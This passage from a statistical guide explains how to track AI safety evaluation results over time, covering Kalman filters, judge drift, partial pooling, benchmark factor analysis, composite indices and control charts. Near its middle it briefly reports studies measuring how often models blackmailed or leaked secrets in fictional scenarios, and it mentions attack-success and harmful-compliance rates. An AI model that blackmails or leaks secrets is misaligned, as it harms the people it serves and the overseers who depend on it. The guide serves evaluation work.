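If these had been two test rounds, all six indicators would have shown AI becoming more dangerous, even though no response had changed. Zhang had no human labels, so it is unclear which wording is closer to the truth.

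Across all 12 wordings, the rates for DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2 is about −0.1, so a shared judge doesn't affect every indicator equally. Subtracting the average shift from all six models' rates would overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

The gap between wordings also varied by type of harm. It reached 39.6 points for copyright requests but only 4.3 points for chemical and biological ones. An overall rate that includes copyright could therefore jump when the judge changes, while the rates for more serious harms stay nearly the same.

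### The multivariate state-space model

The Kalman filter for a single drifting rate also works for several rates together. The reported rates y(t) and the true rates θ(t) become lists with one entry per indicator:

y(t) = θ(t) + e(t), where e(t) has covariance matrix R

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + w(t), where w(t) has covariance matrix Q

A covariance matrix is a table with one row and one column per indicator. Its diagonal contains the variances, and the other entries contain the covariances between pairs. The off-diagonal entries of Q describe true rates that drift together, and those of R describe measurement errors that move together. Setting the off-diagonal entries of R to zero, which makes R "diagonal", assumes that the errors are independent.

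Each round, the filter starts from the previous estimates *m*, with covariance matrix V, and calculates

P = V + Q

K = P × (P + R)⁻¹

new estimates = m + K × (y − m)

new covariance matrix = (I − K) × P

The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. K is now a table of weights, so a surprising result for one indicator can change the estimate for another.

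Suppose indicators A and B each have a previous estimate of 10% with a variance of 4.5. Each true rate drifts with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points a month, which adds another 4.5, so the predictions for this month have a variance of 9. The measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 3 points, so their variances are also 9. The true rates haven't changed this month, but a reworded judge prompt raises both reported rates to 16%.

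With a diagonal R, every diagonal entry of P + R is 18, so K gives each new result a weight of 9/18 = 0.5. Both estimates rise to 13.0%. Under the filter's model, the probability that the average true rate is above 10% is 98%, so an analyst would report a real rise in both rates.

With an error correlation of 0.6, the off-diagonal entries of R are 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The inverse of P + R then gives

K = [ 0.55, −0.16 ; −0.16, 0.55 ]

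with a semicolon between the rows. The estimate for A becomes 10 + 0.55 × 6 − 0.16 × 6 = 12.3%, and B gets the same estimate. The negative weight appears because a high result for B makes a shared error more likely, which is a reason to discount the high result for A. The probability of a real rise in the average falls to 92%.

The gap grows with the number of indicators. If ten indicators all went from 10% to 16%, a diagonal R would still give estimates of 13.0%, but the probability that the average had risen would be above 99.99%. With the correct R, the estimates would be 10.8% and the probability 82%.

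These calculations assumed that the true rates drift independently. The next table repeats the two-indicator update with a correlation of 0.6 in the predicted true rates, in the errors, in both or in neither:

| Correlation of true rates | Correlation of errors | New estimates if A and B are both measured at 16% | New estimates if A is measured at 16% and B at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A 13.0%, B 13.0% | A 13.0%, B 10.0% |
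| 0 | 0.6 | A 12.3%, B 12.3% | A 13.3%, B 9.0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | A 13.7%, B 13.7% | A 12.7%, B 11.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | A 13.0%, B 13.0% | A 13.0%, B 10.0% |

In the last column, B's result exactly matches its prediction, but its estimate falls to 9.0% if the errors are correlated and rises to 11.0% if the true rates are correlated. An analyst who puts an observed correlation between two indicators in the wrong matrix will therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

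### When the new judge stays

Even the correct sampling covariance only briefly limits the error caused by a new judge, because the filter assumes that errors in one round do not carry over to the next. If the reworded judge prompt stays in use, both indicators will stay near 16%, and the estimates for successive months will be 12.3%, 13.8%, 14.7% and 15.3%. With a diagonal R, they would be 13.0%, 14.5%, 15.3% and 15.6%. Modelling the correlation therefore delays the false rise in the estimates by about a month.

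A lasting shift needs its own term in the model. Official statisticians face the same problem when they redesign a survey. Van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, studied a Dutch survey that switched from face-to-face interviews to telephone interviews in 2005. They estimate the change in the survey's bias as a jump on the date of the redesign. For several safety indicators, the first equation of the model becomes

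y(t) = θ(t) + b × d(t) + e(t)

where d(t) is 0 before the judge change and 1 afterwards, and *b* has a separate shift for each indicator.

This only works if the true rates didn't also jump on that date. A long series also can't make up for the lack of a direct comparison. Because the true rate keeps drifting, the estimated shift for one indicator would have a standard error of about 3.7 points with the example's drift and error, even with unlimited rounds before and after the change. Van den Brakel and Roels recommend running the old and new methods side by side where the budget allows. They cite a US health survey that changed its design in 1997 without an overlap, which gave the impression that childhood asthma had declined.

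A parallel run is much cheaper for AI tests than for surveys, because a new judge can score old transcripts. Suppose the new judge flags every response the old judge flagged, plus another 6% of all responses, so the measured rate rises by 6 percentage points. Rescoring 600 old responses would measure this shift with a standard error of about 1 point. In Sunkavalli's essay study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge lowered scores for the same essays by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed the false decline on average, but left an error of about 7 points in a typical deployment.

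If another company runs the judge, developers may not know when it has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled responses, called anchors, and regularly sending them to the current judge. The product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. In the state-space model, the anchor rate is an extra indicator whose true value never drifts. Li tested the idea on chat responses and summaries. In the main test, the method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. When a stricter judge prompt caused false alarms about the product, the method correctly attributed them to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

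Anchors have to resemble the responses they are used to correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open judges on machine learning research proposals. The newer Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the confidence interval included zero. Correcting the pool's scores by the anchor shift would have introduced an error.

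Some judge changes can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a constant. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which left almost nothing to recalibrate. A new judge can also rank responses differently, and then the old scores don't contain enough information to reconstruct the new ones. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 judge calls to find out which problem is present. They recommend rescoring the old material if the ranking has changed, and not using the new judge if the scores have bunched together. They had tried their proposed audit thresholds on only two later pairs of models.

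### Why a short series can't separate Q from R

The data contain some information that helps separate correlated measurement errors from correlated real changes. If an error raises two indicators in one round, both fall back in the next, whereas a real joint rise persists. In the model, where Q is the covariance matrix of the real changes and R is that of the measurement errors, the observed changes between rounds have covariance matrix Q + 2R, and the covariance between neighbouring changes is −R. With enough rounds, an analyst could estimate R from these reversals and subtract 2R from the covariance of the observed changes to get Q.

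Six rounds give only five changes. In the two-indicator example with correlated errors and independent drift, the changes in A and B have a correlation of 0.48. Even if the five changes were independent, an observed correlation of 0.48 would have a 95% interval from about −0.70 to 0.96. Estimating R from the reversals is harder still, and would take roughly 100 monthly rounds before the estimated error covariance was typically twice its standard error.

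More sophisticated fitting helps, but less than analysts might expect. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) simulated series of 100 observations from a simple model with one hidden value, then tried to recover its parameters. In about 30% of the simulations, using estimated rather than true parameters increased the error in the hidden values by at least 50%. The problems were worst when measurement error exceeded drift, as it usually does in small safety tests, and some remained with 500 observations. They were milder for the drifting-level model used here. Supplying the true measurement error didn't always solve them, so although short series need an external R, it may not be enough.

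Adding indicators makes the problem worse. A covariance matrix for *k* indicators has k(k + 1)/2 different entries, so Q and R together have k(k + 1):

| Indicators | Unknown entries in Q and R | Results from six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 110 | 60 |

Measuring R separately removes half of the unknowns. If an analyst also assumes that all true rates drift by the same amount and that every pair has the same correlation, Q has only two unknown numbers, which the analyst can vary in a sensitivity analysis. The analyst can also simplify Q with latent factors, a few unobserved quantities that explain the shared movement.

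### Measuring R outside the series

The analyst can estimate the sampling part of R from the individual results in each round. The covariance formula is enough for yes-or-no criteria applied to the same attempts, but the bootstrap is more flexible. The analyst resamples the prompts with replacement to form a set of the original size, recalculates every indicator on it, and repeats this a few thousand times. The covariance matrix of the recalculated rates is the estimate. Keeping all attempts and verdicts for a prompt together preserves the clustering and the overlap between indicators.

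In the earlier example, only 17 of 100 responses met either criterion, so even this estimate would be rough. Combining several rounds would improve it if the prompts, the judge and the relationship between the criteria stayed similar. As with paired tests, outsiders would need the individual verdicts, or at least the counts for each pair of criteria, to calculate it.

Scoring transcripts twice with the same judge shows how much of the noise comes from random verdicts, but it doesn't reveal errors the judge makes consistently. The sampling formula uses the recorded verdicts, so it already includes the random noise, and the analyst shouldn't add it to R again. Double scoring does show whether a more consistent judge would help, though often it won't help much. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between repeated scores from the same judge made up 7.8% of the total variance. The judges' overall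 strictness accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for another 14.3%.

If several judges score the same transcripts, the analyst can calculate every indicator separately for each judge and see how the indicators vary together across judges. Across Zhang's 12 wordings, the rate for DeepSeek V3 had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, while sampling 400 requests would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. A developer who changed the wording at random every round would need to add the larger, wording-related covariance to R. If the wording stays the same, its bias is mostly constant and doesn't belong in R.

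Two or three judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposed framework for monitoring AI risks, therefore gives each judge its own fixed adjustment and limits its conclusions to the judges it used. It also repeats the reliability checks on recent samples.

With human labels, the analyst can separate mistakes from true similarity. Hossain and colleagues mark each judge's verdict as right or wrong on a calibration set and correlate these marks. They then apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the noisy estimated matrix towards a simpler one. For two safety criteria, the analyst would subtract the human label from the judge's verdict for each criterion and correlate the differences. These correlations capture the judge's mistakes but not the noise from the choice of prompts, so they can't replace the bootstrap.

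Developers can also reduce the correlation at its source. When Sunkavalli asked judges to score each criterion in a separate call instead of all five at once, the median halo across six cheaper judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Using different prompts for each indicator would make the indicators' sampling errors independent, which would make averages of the indicators more precise but differences between them less precise. It would also require more testing.

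### What the filter assumes

The multivariate filter depends on several assumptions that safety data can violate:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relationships | Rates approach zero | Estimates can become negative | Let the log-odds drift and model the joint outcomes directly |
| Normal errors | One round has an extreme result | A single bad number moves several estimates | Use a robust filter |
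| Stable covariances | Rates fall, or criteria start to overlap more | The filter weights results incorrectly and misstates its uncertainty | Recalculate R regularly from smoothed rates |
| Errors independent between rounds | Testers reuse prompts or a biased judge | The filter mistakes lasting errors for true values and is overconfident | Add a term for lasting errors |
| Errors unrelated to drift | A new model changes both its behaviour and the judge's mistakes | The estimated change can be too large or too small | Collect new human labels for each model |

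Reusing prompts makes comparisons between rounds more precise, but an unusually easy set of prompts raises the rate in every round, so the errors are correlated across rounds. An ordinary filter then understates the uncertainty, as in Kurtz and Lin's simulation. The analyst should include a lasting prompt effect in the model, or limit the claim to changes on that set of prompts.

Drift and error can also be correlated with each other, which is a separate problem from correlations within R. *Insights from Kalman Filtering with Correlated Noises Recursive Least-Square Algorithm* (Khalid, 2025) adds a third matrix for this correlation, but estimating that matrix from a few test rounds would be even harder. Such a correlation is plausible when AI judges score the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves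 because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. If a developer's models gradually overtook the judge, that bias could disappear and hide part of the improvement.

To handle extreme results, some robust filters replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, such as Student's t, so that a surprising value has less influence. *EMORF/S* (Chughtai, Tahir and Uppal, 2023) instead presents a filter that classifies each measurement as an outlier or not. If one indicator gives an absurd result, the filter almost ignores it, removes its correlations with the others, and keeps using the remaining indicators and their correlations. The method assumes that outliers occur independently in each indicator. That assumption may suit a data entry mistake, but a faulty judge update can distort every indicator in the same round.

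Chughtai and colleagues tested their filter on simulated tracking of a moving target. Nobody seems to have published work applying a multivariate Kalman filter to AI safety indicators, at least among research preprints since 2024, so we don't know how well any of these versions would work on real attack success rates.

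## Borrowing information across indicators and models

Safety tests often split a small sample into even smaller ones. A developer with 100 attacks may want a success rate for each of five attack categories. With 20 attacks per category, a rate of 15% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A single overall rate is less noisy but hides the differences between categories. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates all the rates together and pulls each one towards the others, with a stronger pull on rates that have less data.

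### Shrinkage in five attack categories

The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

pooled estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s² is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between categories. Partial pooling leaves each category's observed rate unchanged when the weight is 1 and replaces it with the overall rate when the weight is 0. The Kalman filter's weight has the same form, with the variance of the prediction in place of τ². The filter borrows information from earlier rounds instead of other categories.

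Suppose the attacks succeed 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 times out of 20, for an overall rate of 15%. In squared percentage points, the sampling variance at that rate is 15 × 85 / 20 = 63.75, and the variance of the five observed rates is 137.5. The observed variance reflects both real differences and sampling noise, so subtracting the sampling variance gives an estimate of 73.75 for τ². The weight is then 73.75 / 137.5, or 0.54.

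| Category | Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 9.6% |
| B | 2 | 10% | 12.3% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12.3% |
| D | 3 | 15% | 15.0% |
| E | 7 | 35% | 25.7% |

If the true rates follow a beta distribution, this amounts to adding about 17 imaginary attacks, 2.6 of them successful, to each category. In the same example, a category with 200 attacks would have a weight of 0.92, and one with 5 attacks would have a weight of 0.22.

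The 35% is suspect because the highest of the five observed rates would average about 24% even if all five categories had a true rate of 15%. If the true rates are draws from one distribution with the estimated spread, pooling reduces the typical error from 8.0 to about 6.3 points.

But category E may really be dangerous. Suppose the true rates are 10% in the first four categories and 35% in E, and the developer repeats the test many times with the weight fixed at 0.54. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be:

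| | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each category with a true rate of 10% | 6.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Category E, with a true rate of 35% | 10.7 points | 11.5 points |
| All five categories | 7.7 points | 6.8 points |

Pooling improves accuracy on average but makes the estimate for the most dangerous category, E, slightly worse. It also biases the estimate for E downward, by 9 points on average. If the developer investigates any category with a rate of at least 30%, it would investigate E in 75% of tests using the observed rate, but in only 26% using the pooled estimate. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing a dangerous category should therefore look at the unpooled rates too.

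Five categories are also too few to estimate precisely how much to pool. Assuming normally distributed rates, the 95% interval for the weight runs from 0 to about 0.94. A full Bayesian model averages over the plausible values of τ instead of picking one, but with so few categories, its results depend heavily on the prior for τ.

### Which categories are alike enough to pool

Partial pooling assumes that categories A to E are exchangeable. Their true rates can differ, but before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in one category than in another.

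This assumption is often false in safety testing. A developer may have built a filter against biological misuse but nothing comparable against fraud. Shrinking both rates towards a common average would then understate both the filter's effectiveness and the fraud problem.

Covariates, which are known facts about each category, can relax the exchangeability assumption. The analyst fits a regression and pulls each rate towards the value predicted for that category, so only the remaining differences have to be exchangeable. Suppose the previous model's results predict a rate of 30% for category E, and true rates typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. The weight on the new result falls to 25 / (25 + 63.75) = 0.28, but the estimate is 31.4%, much closer to the observed 35% than before. But a prediction based on the old model makes a sudden change in the new one harder to see.

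Another option is to pool within groups, such as categories covered by the same safeguard. Each group needs several members, since a category alone in its group has no others to borrow information from. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the rates, because otherwise the grouping will reproduce the noise in those rates.

### Hierarchical models for AI evaluation

A hierarchical model combines these ideas in one calculation. It has one level for the results, one for the true rates and one for the distribution of those rates. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations.

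A simple version for success rates is the beta-binomial model, which Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, apply to the average score of an AI model over several tasks:

successes on task j ~ Binomial(Nⱼ, θⱼ)

θⱼ ~ Beta(α, β)

Nⱼ is the number of test questions and θⱼ is the true success rate. Each AI model has its own α and β, which also have priors, so the data help determine the amount of shrinkage. The main application was an image benchmark with 16 models.

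Their small simulation shows how much the priors can matter. Two models answer 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions on three tasks. Both get half right on the two large tasks, but on the small one model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. The bootstrap interval for A's average score minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points, which correctly identifies B as better.

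However, the priors for this example were centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions, so they favoured B before the test. If both priors were equally strong but centred on 50%, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 0.7 points and include zero. The simulation therefore shows that a correct prior can produce a clear result when the data alone are inconclusive, which is poor evidence for using such a prior when nobody knows the answer.

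Leaving out the shared level can also bias the average over prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give every prompt its own beta prior and treat the prompts as independent, which they describe as a practical starting point. If a tester does this with uniform priors, tries 100 prompts five times each, and no attack succeeds, every prompt has an estimated success rate of 1/7. The average over the prompts is then 14%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 17%. Each prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so together they add 100 successes to a test that had none. A hierarchical model would pool the 100 prompts and estimate that most rates are close to zero.

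Separate posteriors make it easy to decide which prompt to try next. Kher and colleagues' algorithm picks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts are above a chosen threshold. It needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two benchmarks for AI agents, but had little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way.

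*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) is the most thorough test of pooling. It adapts the Fay–Herriot model, which survey statisticians have used since 1979 to make estimates for small areas. The method first calculates a prediction-powered estimate for each category, then pulls it towards the value a regression predicts from what is known about the category. An extended version also borrows more information from categories in the same branch of a taxonomy.

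In the first test, they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions for each. They had the answers to all 9,324 questions, so they could calculate the true errors. The predictions came from the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Each task type on its own | 8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 7.4 points |
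| The same estimate with smoothing | 6.1 points |
| With smoothing and the taxonomy | 5.9 points |

Most of the gain came from good predictors. Shrinking all task types towards a common average, with no other information, barely improved on the separate estimates, probably because the true accuracies differ so much. If they had a standard deviation of 25 points, the weight on each type's own result would be about 0.9, so pooling could help only a little.

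The second test used 68,371 satisfaction ratings of chatbot responses, grouped into 63 categories by model and conversation type. With 10% of the ratings, smoothing reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 100. In the quarter of categories with the least data, the average 95% interval shrank from 15 points to 7.

These results are good, but neither dataset measures safety, and attack success rates pose a problem that satisfaction ratings don't. The Fay–Herriot model treats each category's sampling variance as known. If a category has no successful attacks, its calculated variance is zero, as in the Kalman filter, and the model doesn't pool the category where pooling would help most. Using a beta-binomial model, or calculating the variance from the pooled rate as in the five-category example, avoids this.

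The method also needs a random sample. When Kawano and colleagues sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, the estimates stayed biased however many ratings they added. Developers who review mostly flagged conversations would have the same problem. The best smoothing model depended on which predictors were available, so Kawano and colleagues recommend comparing several by cross-validation, which fits each model on part of the sample and checks it on the rest. The check must correct for noise in the held-out ratings, because a version without this correction overstated the error several times over in their tests.

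### Latent factors and general capability

Partial pooling treats rates as similar, whereas a latent-factor model estimates how they are related. The factor is an unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain why several indicators vary together. For AI model *i* and indicator *j*,

score = average for j + loading of j × factor of i + remainder

A loading measures how strongly an indicator depends on the factor. If all scores are standardised and the remainders are independent, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. A loading can be negative, in which case a better score on one indicator goes with a worse score on others.

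If safety indicators share a strong factor, a few of them are enough to estimate it, and a single safety index makes sense. But that factor might not be safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) raised the concern that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a company could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

In one study, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, was used to combine twelve capability benchmarks into one score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models. It correlated at 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of how well responses match human preferences. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench is about as closely related to capability as a typical capability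 benchmark. But MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both reward helpful answers, so this result doesn't establish that more capable models resist attacks better.

A later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents and measured capability with the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model decides whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. A developer could thus make R-Judge look closely tied to capability or almost independent of it by choosing the scoring formula.

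*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions give too little information for an answer, so a model can fail them through prejudice or poor reasoning.

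### Evidence for and against a common safety factor

Even if capability explains some safety scores, the remaining variation could have a common factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest factor analysis of safety benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability on eight benchmarks from the model's individual answers, allowing for question difficulty, and then looks for factors in the results of the 134 models with complete data.

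| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Poor: a misfit index of 0.32, where a close fit is below 0.06 |
| Two | 69% | Below the usual standard: a comparative fit of 0.88, where 0.95 is acceptable |
| Three | 77% | Acceptable on the comparative measure, at 0.97 |

They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were practically uncorrelated (0.01), while strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65. The number of factors is uncertain, because some criteria favoured two and the misfit index never indicated a close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat only the finding of at least two factors as robust, which is enough to reject a single safety score for these benchmarks.

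It is less certain what the factors represent. The four benchmarks in the strictness group all use language models as judges. The two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and an automatic measure of text similarity, and the two in the contextual harm group are the only ones that search responses for fixed phrases. Benchmarks that share a scoring method have correlated errors, so the factors could partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored.

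Desai and colleagues found direct evidence for such an effect. A shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they distinguished benchmarks only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. Safety benchmarks for the same concept were often only weakly correlated, particularly for refusal and bias. A developer who replaces one refusal benchmark with another may therefore be measuring something different.

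Wang and colleagues found even less shared structure in agent safety. Besides R-Judge, they used InjecAgent, which tests resistance to hidden instructions, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Among the 18 models that completed all three, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22.

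They checked for a factor with Horn's parallel analysis, which compares the components of the real data with those of random data of the same size. The data covered five variables, the three safety benchmarks plus MMLU and GPQA. The largest component of the ranked scores explained 40.8% of the variance, equivalent to about 2.04 variables. The largest component of random data exceeds 2.18 one time in twenty, so the test retained no factor.

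This is weaker evidence against a common factor than it sounds. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate factor could easily go unnoticed. Small panels can also produce spurious correlations. Across the first seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across all 18 it was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value.

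One strong correlation remained after adjusting for capability, 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so some safety indicators agree when they measure nearly the same behaviour. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks.

### Differences between models and changes over time

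All these correlations compare different models, but a trend concerns changes in one system or in a succession of systems. Two indicators can be closely related across models and still move in opposite directions over time, as in this invented example:

| Model | Harmful compliance, round 1 | Privacy leaks, round 1 | Harmful compliance, round 2 | Privacy leaks, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
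| Y | 10% | 11% | 8% | 13% |
| Z | 20% | 21% | 18% | 23% |

In each round, the correlation between harmful compliance and privacy leaks across models is 1, possibly because developers that invest more in safety have low rates on both. Between rounds, however, harmful compliance fell by 2 points in every model while privacy leaks rose by 2 points. Anyone who tracked only compliance because it predicts leaks so well across models would wrongly conclude that privacy had improved.

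Indicators that are uncorrelated across models could still all improve together if every developer adopted the same new safeguard. In the state-space model for several indicators, Q describes how the true rates change together, so loadings estimated from 134 models at a single point in time can't replace it. To estimate Q, the analyst needs to correlate the indicators' changes between successive rounds or versions, but there are rarely enough rounds or versions to do this.

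Some evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that the relationship between capability and safety may differ from one set of models to another. They measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. In the original 21 models, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.45. In 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07, although the samples were too small to establish that the relationship had changed. Among models from the same developer, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others.

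The main patterns that Desai and colleagues found held separately for models released before and after October 2024. This suggests that the same kinds of benchmark still rank models similarly, but it doesn't show whether the scores rise and fall together as a company updates its product.

### What goes into a composite safety index

A composite index, which is a weighted average of several indicators, can be justified in two ways. First, the indicators may all be imperfect measurements of one factor. They should then correlate, and averaging them removes some of their separate errors. Second, the index may define what counts as good overall. Desai and colleagues give the example of the APGAR score for newborn babies, whose five components don't need to correlate. There is no good evidence for a single safety factor, so a safety index needs the second justification, and its weights are value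 judgments.

Equal weights are a value judgment too, because a behaviour measured by several similar benchmarks is counted several times. Suppose an index averages eight benchmarks, of which three reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless ones. A new model refuses more of everything, gaining 10 points on each of the first three and losing 20 on the fourth. If the other scores stay the same, the index rises by 1.25 points. If two of the three refusal benchmarks were removed, it would fall by about 1.7 points.

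The direction of each score also matters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged two refusal benchmarks with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The strictest models did well on the refusal benchmarks and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so the scores partly cancelled out. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, a 25-question test reproduced the ranking of models on the full average much better, with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. But the reversed index measures strictness, so a model can get a high score by refusing harmless requests. A developer who wants an index of good behaviour would need to keep the original direction and accept that the components conflict.

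Setting an index's weights statistically still requires judgment. Principal component analysis gives more weight to indicators that vary together, whether or not they are the most important. If help with biological weapons correlated only weakly with other harms, the method would give it a low weight, and a large increase in that risk would barely change the index. Developers who publish an index should therefore fix its weights in advance and report every component with it.

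## Repeated checks and false alarms

A developer who publishes every component of a safety index each month has twelve chances a year to mistake random variation in a given component for a decline. If nothing has changed and the monthly tests are independent, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year for a given component is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With twenty components, the developer can expect 20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a year. Holm's procedure and similar corrections for multiple comparisons need a fixed list of tests, and monitoring with no planned end date doesn't have one.

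Pooling all the results so far before each check makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly. The tests then share most of their data, so twelve equally spaced checks give about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm instead of 46%. If the checks continue forever, the chance still approaches 100%.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the documentation of the Python library glide, simulates an AI assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, and the alarm threshold is 30%. Every week for 50 weeks, a model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. Calculating a new confidence interval each week produced false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

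### Shewhart charts

Manufacturers have long had the same problem with defect rates, and they use control charts to handle it. The oldest type is the Shewhart chart, which compares each new result with fixed limits. For success rates, the developer sets it up in three steps:

1. Estimate the baseline rate from an initial series of rounds.
2. Calculate the standard error of a single round at that rate.
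3. Draw limits three standard errors above and below the baseline, and raise an alarm when a result falls outside them.

The six invented rounds from earlier have a baseline of 9.2%, with 100 attacks per round. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the limits are 0.5% and 17.9%, and a round needs at least 18 successful attacks to signal a deterioration. The jump to 14% in round 3 would not have set off an alarm.

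Analysts judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of rounds until an alarm. This should be long while the rate is unchanged and short after the rate worsens, when it measures the detection delay. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the standard figure for three-sigma limits, one false alarm in 370 observations. That figure assumes normally distributed measurements and counts alarms in both directions, so the upper limit alone would give one in about 740. Binomial counts at low rates have a longer upper tail, which makes false alarms more frequent. At a rate of 9.2%, the probability of 18 or more successes is 0.43%, or one false alarm in 232 rounds.

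This still produces far fewer false alarms than monthly tests at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm in a year is about 5% for one indicator, and twenty indicators would produce about one false alarm a year instead of twelve.

However, the chart is nearly useless for detecting improvement. Only a round with no successes falls below the lower limit, and even if the true rate halved to 4.6%, that would happen about once in 111 rounds. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* describes setting the limits from exact probabilities instead of standard errors. This corrects the false alarm rate, but the number of successes in 100 attacks still can't fall far below the 9.2 expected at a rate of 9.2%.

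### CUSUM and weighted averages

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a Shewhart chart uses only the current observation, which is fine for large, abrupt shifts but wastes information about small, persistent ones. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. For a rise in the number of successes x(t),

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

The total starts at zero, and the chart signals an alarm when the total reaches a limit *h*. The reference value *k* is set between the number of successes expected at the baseline rate and the number expected at the rate the developer wants to detect. Results below *k* reduce the total, but never below zero, so a long run of low results doesn't delay the next alarm.

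JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* and related documentation use standard errors as units and by default set *k* halfway between the two rates. For detecting a doubling from 9.2% to 18.4%, this gives a *k* of 13.8 successes per round. The binomial probabilities give a slightly better value of 13.4, which this example rounds to 13, with *h* set to 6. Three rounds with 15, 16 and 14 successes then bring the running total of successes above *k* to 2, 5 and 6. This triggers an alarm, although none of the three rounds would trigger one on the Shewhart chart.

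| Average number of rounds until an alarm | Shewhart chart (18 or more successes) | CUSUM (k = 13, h = 6) |
|---|---|---|
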